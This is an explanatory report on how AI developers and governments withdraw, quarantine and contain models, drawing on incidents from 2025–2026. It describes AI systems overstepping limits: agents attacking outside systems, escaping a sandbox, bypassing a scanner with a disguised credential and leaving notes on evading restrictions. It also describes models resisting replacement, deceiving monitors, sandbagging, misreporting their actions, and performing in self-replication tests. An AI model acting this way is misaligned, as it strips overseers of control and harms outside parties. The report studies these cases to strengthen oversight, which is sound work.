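Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It said that Amazon's technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that the government would halt nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to the whole industry. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the response was disproportionate. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending computer systems need to ask.

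Later tests by Anthropic supported this. In one case, Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If the tests are right, the withdrawal took almost no dangerous ability away from anyone. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it because most of the models were on sale to the public.

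A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the report seriously, and that a voluntary pause or repair would have avoided the order. This argument is weak for Fable 5 but stronger for emergencies in general. On 12 June, officials had an alarming report from a large company and a developer that disputed it. If a similar report had concerned a model trying to escape, waiting for a full investigation could have been a serious mistake. Suspending a model for a few days does much less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, as long as someone lifts the suspension if the evidence proves weak.

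The Trump administration's earlier conflicts with Anthropic made its judgement harder to trust. It had declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits to military uses of its models. Both Anthropic's critics and its defenders could see the June order as part of that dispute.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he ended the licence requirement for both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), written by an engineering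 company, found the model working on Amazon's cloud service that day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

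It isn't certain that the classifier changed Lutnick's mind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, especially on access by foreign nationals. The government had ordered the withdrawal to keep foreigners from using the model, but the department then dropped the licence requirement altogether, so foreigners could use it again and Anthropic did not have to start checking nationality.

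Nobody involved proposed deleting the weights. While the order was in force, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable 5 back on sale, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic has since released successors and sells Claude Fable 5.2 through the same three large cloud companies.

### Gemma and the copies Google did not hold

Google could withdraw much less when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. On 30 October 2025, she wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her, with links to news articles that did not support it. She considered this defamation and demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could control it.

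Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. Google said Gemma was a tool for developers, and that non-developers had been using the site to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone could download the weights.

This was a reasonable response to the problem Google described, since casual visitors were the people most likely to believe a false accusation, but it was far from what Blackburn had asked for. Google could also have closed the programming interface and taken down the downloads it controlled, though this would not have removed the copies people already had. Google had counted more than 200 million downloads of Gemma models by August 2025. Many of those will have been repeats by automated systems, but even a small fraction of them would leave more copies than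 any company could trace.

In its terms of use at the time, Google reserved the right to restrict Gemma remotely and required users to delete their copies if it ended their licence. A company that wants to stay within the law would comply, but someone who ignored the terms could keep using the model, because a downloaded copy runs without contacting Google.

### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent. BitTorrent passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

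Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a page that helped people fetch the files. The page came down, but the files continued to circulate. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. In July, the company published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

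LLaMA could not act by itself in any useful way, so the leak did little direct harm. But it showed that a copyright claim, a takedown request and the resources of one of the world's largest companies could not bring a copied model back. Meta had also given every approved researcher a complete file, so it depended on all of them to be careful.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

A developer that withdraws a hosted model still has to decide what to do with its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on.

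Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model and lose something when it is withdrawn, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks it possible, though very uncertain, that models have preferences that matter morally. The last reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and other models had argued against being replaced, and when they had no acceptable way to object, their concern about being replaced sometimes led them to misbehave.

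Keeping the weights might make a model less inclined to resist retirement, because retirement would no longer be final. This would require the model to know about the promise, believe it and care more about the survival of its weights than about continuing to run. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold. However, storing a few terabytes costs very little compared with keeping a model available to customers. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number.

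Anthropic has since shown that a model can remain available after it is retired. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and in February it announced that paying users of its chat service could still talk to the model and that developers could request access. Anthropic had also interviewed the model about its retirement, and set up a blog for it after the model expressed an interest in writing.

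If a developer preserves a model it no longer trusts, a thief could steal the file or an employee could run the model again. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is also in tension with its earlier policy of deleting weights that it could not protect properly. In its January 2026 guidelines for Claude's character, Anthropic allowed exceptions to the promise in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, but did not say whether a model's attempt to escape would qualify.

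Deleting a model would prevent investigators from running it to find out what had gone wrong. A developer could instead keep a single encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection and delete the rest. This would preserve the evidence and very likely satisfy the promise, while leaving only one copy to steal.

### What a quick withdrawal would need

How quickly a model can be withdrawn depends first on how many companies have to act. Anthropic could not end access to Fable 5 by itself, because customers also reached the model through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub. All the evidence suggests that these partners cooperated promptly, and Amazon had been the one to raise the alarm. A partner that doubted the danger, or whose on-call staff did not answer on a Friday night, would have left the model running. The surest arrangement is a single operator with a switch that works at every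 site. A developer that wants the extra sales partners bring could require them by contract to let it cut off a model directly.

The operator also needs to know where every copy is. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already keep a register of the places that store their unreleased weights, which is most of what this requires. The register would have to include checkpoints, backups and closely related models with other names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with two sets of filters, so withdrawing only one would have left the underlying model in use. Customers face a smaller version of this problem. After the June order, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their software for indirect references to the two models, such as aliases and automatic fallbacks.

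Customers have to be able to manage without the model. In ordinary retirements they get time to prepare. On 31 July 2026, for example, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop several models from Copilot on 1 September and named a replacement for each. Fable 5's customers had no notice, but they had used the model for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. A sudden withdrawal after two years, with hospitals or banks relying on the model, would be far more disruptive, and this would put pressure on the people deciding whether to withdraw it. Developers can reduce that pressure by keeping an older model ready and occasionally testing whether customers' systems switch to it properly. The replacement should differ enough from the withdrawn model that it is unlikely to have the same fault.

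Finally, someone must have the authority to decide before the evidence is complete. Anthropic's leaders refused informal requests for several hours, then obeyed a legal order within one evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). This let the government act quickly, but nobody outside the department had to check whether the jailbreak was serious.

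Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Such a law could let an official suspend a model at once, and require an independent technical review within days to limit the harm from a mistaken order. It would also need to cover models that developers use internally. Export law is a poor substitute because it regulates who receives a technology, and a developer that runs a model only with American staff is not exporting anything.

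## The shutdown of OpenAI's internal research model

OpenAI's shutdown of the research model that led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest public precedent for removing a system because of its own behaviour. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used it for research.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the public announcement of 28 July.

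| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones |
| By 23 July | Locked the weights of the model's family, after all computing jobs that used the family "were reported shut down" |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference on the model and on models derived from it |
| 28 July | Announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access |
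| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint of the same family, which it had only now identified |
| By 26 August | Moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys |

### Ten days to find every copy

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test before it stopped the model. This was a natural first step, since staff had traced the suspicious activity to that test, but the model could still run on other tasks for up to three more days. OpenAI doesn't explain what was still running on 25 July if every job had ended by the 23rd. The phrase "were reported" suggests that the people in charge relied on what individual teams told them, and some teams may have overlooked a job.

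The checkpoint found on 29 July was receiving few requests, which may be why staff missed it, since a search based on activity finds the busiest copies first. OpenAI has not published who was using it or whether it had done any harm. On 28 July, OpenAI had told the public that the research model was deactivated. This may have been accurate for that one model, but readers could easily have concluded that the whole shutdown was complete.

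OpenAI shut down the last known checkpoint ten days after the alert on 19 July. Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 in under five hours. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had to work out what had happened before it could decide what to shut down. A public product is also easier to cut off, because customers reach it through a few known services. Researchers copy an internal model's checkpoints, adapt them and start jobs in many places, and an old experiment can keep running after its owner has moved on.

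A developer therefore needs its inventory of copies before an emergency starts. The inventory should also record which servers have loaded each checkpoint and which other models came from it. Even a careful inventory can have gaps, so it would be safer if servers loaded only weights on an approved list. Staff could then remove a whole family of models from the list, which would also stop any forgotten checkpoint.

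OpenAI is building software to find and halt tests across the company by the type of job, agent or task. It also plans to decide in advance who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. Clearer rules might have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that a suspicious run did not need to be stopped.

### How far the family extends

OpenAI also stopped "derivative models", but hasn't published how many there were or how it defined them. A model made by training one of the checkpoints further clearly counts as a derivative, but a model distilled from the research model's answers is harder to classify. Its weights may have nothing in common with the original's, and a search for copied files would not find it, but it could have learned some of the same behaviour. OpenAI seems aware of this possibility, because it now plans to test the alignment of internal models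 used as "teachers for distillation".

The behaviour also extended beyond one model family. When OpenAI reviewed its past training, it found that agents running on several of its models had, in rare cases, learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Shutting down the research model does not remove similar behaviour from a model that OpenAI trained separately.

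Two other models took part in the July events. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI kept in service although some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied ran on it. The other was an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI stresses that it and Astra had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It is unclear whether the shutdown covered this internal model.

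There are good reasons to treat GPT-5.6 Sol differently. Its part was small, and the version sold has safeguards that OpenAI removed for the tests. But it was the only one of the three with paying customers, and OpenAI has not said whether that influenced its decision.

### Quarantine without deletion

In its August summary, OpenAI calls the result "quarantining" the weights. The company removed the available copies from their original locations, so it probably deleted some duplicates, but it kept at least one set of files. Neither the technical report nor OpenAI's public posts about the incident mention deleting the model altogether or how long the company will keep it.

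Changing the encryption keys is a sensible precaution, because agents had read many of OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July. An old key would not open the newly encrypted files, but it would still open any encrypted copy taken before the change. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had begun changing the keys, but did not say it had finished.

Keeping the model lets investigators run it again under close guard, to find out whether it would attack in other circumstances or whether a change in its training would have prevented the attack. So far, outsiders haven't been able to do this, since Wijk and colleagues could not run the model. Keeping the model also means it could be put back into use. OpenAI's technical report sets conditions for turning models back on, including a restricted environment, monitoring and review, but doesn't specify whether the research model could qualify.

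OpenAI could have deleted every copy after the investigation, which would have removed the risk of theft or careless reuse, provided that the inventory was complete. Like the shutdown, deletion would have missed any checkpoint not on the inventory, and staff would have lost the reference copy that could help them recognise it.

### What stayed behind after the agents stopped

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Six days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the internal model from Astra's family regained administrator rights on OpenAI's network by using access material that earlier agents had left behind.

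When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it therefore had to clean up as well as stop the tests. In the first hours of that day, staff:

- ended six groups of programs that agents had started;
- disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

They also wiped the machines they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Rebuilding takes longer than removing items one by one, but it is more dependable because staff may not find every item. Some of the agents' files were on another company's service, which OpenAI could not rebuild, so it had to arrange for someone to preserve those files as evidence and then take them down.

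Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. A later model could follow such notes even if OpenAI had destroyed the weights of the model that wrote them.

### The long-horizon model that came back

OpenAI had already temporarily withdrawn another internal model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods. The company had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. But during limited use by staff, it kept trying to get around restrictions that had made earlier models give up.

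In one case, staff asked the model to compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner, and openly described what it was doing.

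OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's actions together, because actions that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, staff recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though it did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no numbers. Staff rated all the missed actions as low severity. One was the model's command to end every program it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and had no effect, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

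OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The company published this account the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests behind that attack, so the lessons from the pause had not yet protected the company against another model.

The pause could not undo the effects of the GitHub post. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method it described. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The information in this case was harmless and even useful.

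An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer thought it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hindered its own research. That is encouraging, but staff also had a reason to want the model back because it was popular, and the people who judged whether the repairs were good enough worked for OpenAI, which benefited from the model's return.

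### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive in tests than the previous version and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had also fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization".

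*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Pearl considers the model a faulty product and sees no sign that it had a new tendency to "go rogue".

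That is a fair reading of the published findings, which don't include an attack or an escape. The faults still matter for control. Agents in several of OpenAI's incidents had looked for unapproved tools when the approved ones failed, and a developer that relies partly on a model's own account of its work needs that account to be honest.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to give up or do only part of the work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to persist through difficulties. If Jain is right, some of the training that makes an agent more useful may also make it more likely to exceed its permissions, and developers will have to keep deciding how much of that risk to accept.

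OpenAI has not published the test scores or the standard that the model failed to meet. According to Stanciuc, the company will work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one. A developer can cancel a release and keep the weights, and engineers can often return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later stages of training.

| | Research model behind the July attack | Long-horizon model | GPT-6.1 Astra |
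|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Attacked other systems | Got around its restrictions | Less honest and exceeded its permissions in tests |
| Users at the time | A few staff | A limited group of staff | No customers yet |
| What OpenAI stopped | All training and inference | Internal access | Public release |
| Afterwards | Weights in restricted storage | Limited access restored | Work moved to later models |

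### Why a harder case could go differently

OpenAI had full control of the servers that ran the research model, and there is no public evidence of a copy elsewhere. Staff could end jobs, lock files and rebuild machines without asking anyone's permission, but these steps would not have worked on a copy outside the company.

OpenAI also reports no attempt by the agents to prevent their shutdown. They were trying to pass a test, and someone outside the sandbox ended their runs, so they may never have had a chance to react. But on 19 July some of them had administrator rights over a research cluster and had read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents trying to keep running could have used that access to hide jobs or slow the response. The July shutdown did not test whether staff could overcome such resistance.

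The shutdown delayed some of OpenAI's research but took nothing away from customers, so it did not show whether the company would keep a profitable model switched off for months.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the shutdown is complete. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company did not cover its repairs, and OpenAI found the last known checkpoint only after it had announced the model's deactivation. The government could have done little if OpenAI had decided to keep the model running. Transformer notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of the risks from internal use, but does not let officials order a company to act on them. From January 2028, a new Illinois law will require outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. Auditors could then check whether a quarantined model had stayed in storage,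 but only if the developer had promised this in its plan.

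## Whether a system must copy itself out to escape control

OpenAI could shut down its research model because every known copy ran on servers the company controlled. Some specialists consider weight security the most important safeguard because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computers. Others think a model is more dangerous if it stays inside the company, where it has the developer's chips, credentials and trust. Sceptics doubt that an escaped copy would last long, because it would have to find chips, pay for them and avoid notice.

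The incidents of 2026 mostly support the concern that a system can escape control without copying itself out. Agents attacked other organisations while their weights, as far as anyone has reported, remained where their developers kept them. Nobody has seen a leading model copy itself out and try to survive, so there is little evidence about how bad that would be.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. The report predates the July intrusion and most of the tests described below.

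### Why a copy elsewhere is harder to repair

The best argument for putting weight security first is that it lets developers repair other mistakes. A developer that discovers sabotage can stop the model, check its work and go back to an earlier checkpoint. These steps don't affect a copy on an outside computer, which could also make more copies. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people would then have to disable every copy.

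The same protection works against human thieves. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post by multipliercg that recruits people to work on AI security, lists models that copy themselves out alongside terrorists and governments that steal them. One project it proposes is a map of the ways a model could get its weights past the measures at RAND's security levels SL3 and SL4. The map would show developers which of those measures they can rely on against a model.

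### Tests of the skills needed

The UK AI Security Institute measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent across 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

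AISI ran these tests in controlled settings, with simplified versions of the real tasks. The models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at starting a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It also cautioned that a model could pass every test and still fail at the whole sequence.

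If a model has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and any failure ends the attempt, it completes all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per stage, it completes them in about 66 per cent. A model could also try again. If its failures didn't alert anybody, ten independent attempts at 13 per cent each would give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

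Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested most of the sequence at once. They instructed agents to break into a vulnerable test computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied the weights of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
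|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. But the test was much easier than a real escape. Each target had one simple flaw and no further defences, the researchers supplied suitable chips, and nobody was looking for the copy. The agents were also following instructions, so the results measure their ability and don't show whether they would choose to copy themselves.

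In another experiment, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters copied itself to three more machines in turn, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, but the researchers had prepared the machines.

Developers have given self-replication less weight in their policies. Anthropic stopped treating it as a trigger for ASL-3 protection in 2024, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases, according to Air and colleagues. These changes were easier to defend when models failed nearly every self-replication test.

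### Chips, money and concealment

The sceptics' argument is strongest for the largest models. The 27-billion-weight model ran on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. A 1 TB model would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights, or four if it first compressed them to a quarter of their size. Groups of powerful chips are expensive, and their owners usually notice when someone else is using them, so the copy would have to keep paying for chips or hiding its use of them for as long as it ran. It would also have no developer to improve it, so defenders would soon have better models to help them find it. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023.

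AISI's finding that models struggle to keep a copy running supports this argument, but those results are from 2025. A criminal group or a government that wanted the model could also provide chips to run a copy and help hide it.

An escaped copy does not have to last for years to do harm. OpenAI's agents took about three days to break into Hugging Face's systems and take data. A copy that survived for a week on stolen computing power could do similar damage, and its developer would have no way to stop it. The difficulty of surviving outside the developer's systems is a good reason to doubt that one escaped copy could take over permanently, but it is a weaker reason to leave the weights poorly guarded.

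### What a model can do without leaving

A model that stays on its developer's systems avoids all these difficulties, because the developer pays for the chips, gives it an account and expects it to be active. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that an accident with an internal model was like a new aircraft falling on people "who weren't even passengers". Transformer also describes how a model with no hostile aim might gradually weaken oversight if it concluded that it had to stay in service to finish its instructions.

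The developer can still turn such a model off once someone notices a problem, but that doesn't undo work the model has already done, which may include code for its successor.

A result from December 2026 suggests that an agent could gain much more access than its developer gave it. AISI built the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with security measures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

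AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. An agent at an AI company would face more monitoring, but it would often start with a valid account. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on the limits of an agent's account to keep it away from more sensitive systems.

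### Two studies of unsanctioned actions

AISI's two other studies from 2026 concern what agents do when nobody has told them to attack outsiders. The first is the test in which Claude Mythos 5 misused the live internet connection that AISI had given its agents. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, each inside a virtual machine, to compare two simulated networks. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

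According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

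The agents used a connection to the outside world that they already had. None of them tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July because of unusual outgoing data. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity did not require moving the weights, and stopping the runs was enough to end it.

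The study doesn't show how common such behaviour is in normal use. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. Still, some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

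AISI based its second study on incidents like this one, but simulated the internet so that no one could be harmed. It gave OpenAI models difficult security challenges and recorded whether they carried out a supply-chain attack, planting hostile code in software that other people will install. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

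Clearer instructions reduced unsanctioned actions but did not eliminate them. When AISI specified that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still took such actions in 4 of 49 runs, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). The model often reasoned about the limits of its task and then crossed them. It also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

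The study's main weakness is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. But the results make it harder to rely on a model's good behaviour whenever it has a route to the outside. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

### Models that help to build their own safeguards

Internal access matters more as models do more of a developer's work. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Transformer also reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

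Neither figure measures how much of this code protects the weights, runs the sandboxes or monitors other models. People may write more of those parts themselves and check them more carefully. But ordinary code can also affect security, since the agents in OpenAI's July tests got out through a service for installing software. A model could gain more freedom without breaking a safeguard if it deliberately left a small weakness in one while building it. The weakness would look like an ordinary mistake, and a later model could find it.

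Models can also check far more code and settings than people can, and OpenAI's automated attackers found flaws that its staff had missed. AISI has used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Without this help, more accidental weaknesses would remain. A sensible compromise is for people, or a model from an unrelated family, to review the code that controls weights, networks and shutdown, while the developer's own models do most of the rest.

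### What developers rely on besides containment

Developers' safety documents suggest that they take seriously the danger from a model that is still inside their systems. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that safeguards for GPT-6 Astra had to cover the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users, during development and before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation, but calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. Before staff could use the model widely, it had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access. The monitoring that OpenAI extended after July is a second layer of protection. Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage also relied on monitoring and behavioural tests.

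OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. AISI's study suggests the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference, because a very hard security challenge gives a model more reason to attack others than routine programming does. Together, the results suggest that a model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous when under the most pressure.

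Monitoring has also become less certain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that the model was following instructions. But a developer that relies on alignment first and monitoring second needs monitoring most when alignment has failed, and these tests suggest that it might not work well then.

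### Models that anyone can download

Even if one company guards its model weights well, similar abilities may soon be available elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

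The gap between open-weight and closed models may be even smaller for self-replication. In tests by Air and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, the same rate as GPT-5.4, though Qwen had a smaller file to copy. In some successful runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine.

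This weakens the case for using weight security to keep an ability from spreading, but guarding the weights still gains time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Four months is long enough to repair some software but too short to rebuild a data centre. Weight security also keeps a particular model under its developer's control. If a developer finds that one of its models attacks other systems or deceives its monitors, it still has reason to guard that model even if an equally capable one is public.

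### What restriction costs

Stronger protection can make it harder for outsiders to examine a model. Some of the methods AISI has tested for detecting deliberate underperformance use a model's internal activity, which requires more access than seeing its answers. On small models, these methods held up better on difficult tasks than methods that used only the model's written output, although both did worse on a larger model. A company that keeps its weights in a sealed building would have to let outside testers in, or run the tests itself and ask others to trust the results.

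Restricting the network has a similar effect. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. After the July incident, AISI decided that staff must justify live access each time. This is the right default when real people could be harmed, but evaluators will need more realistic simulations to make up for the lost access.

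Secrecy is a greater problem when the most capable models stay inside the company. Transformer reports that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-horizon model had posted results on GitHub against instructions. Developers send California private assessments of internal risks, which one science adviser reviews. An earlier version of the law would have made these assessments public, but companies opposed it. If a developer isolates a model and says little about it, the public may be safer from an escape but less able to discover sabotage or careless use.

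Isolation also slows research, including safety research. multipliercg observes that company security teams want stronger protection but try not to slow development. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a company that lost four months to stricter isolation could lose much of its lead. Weak isolation also causes delays, as when OpenAI had to pause training in September.
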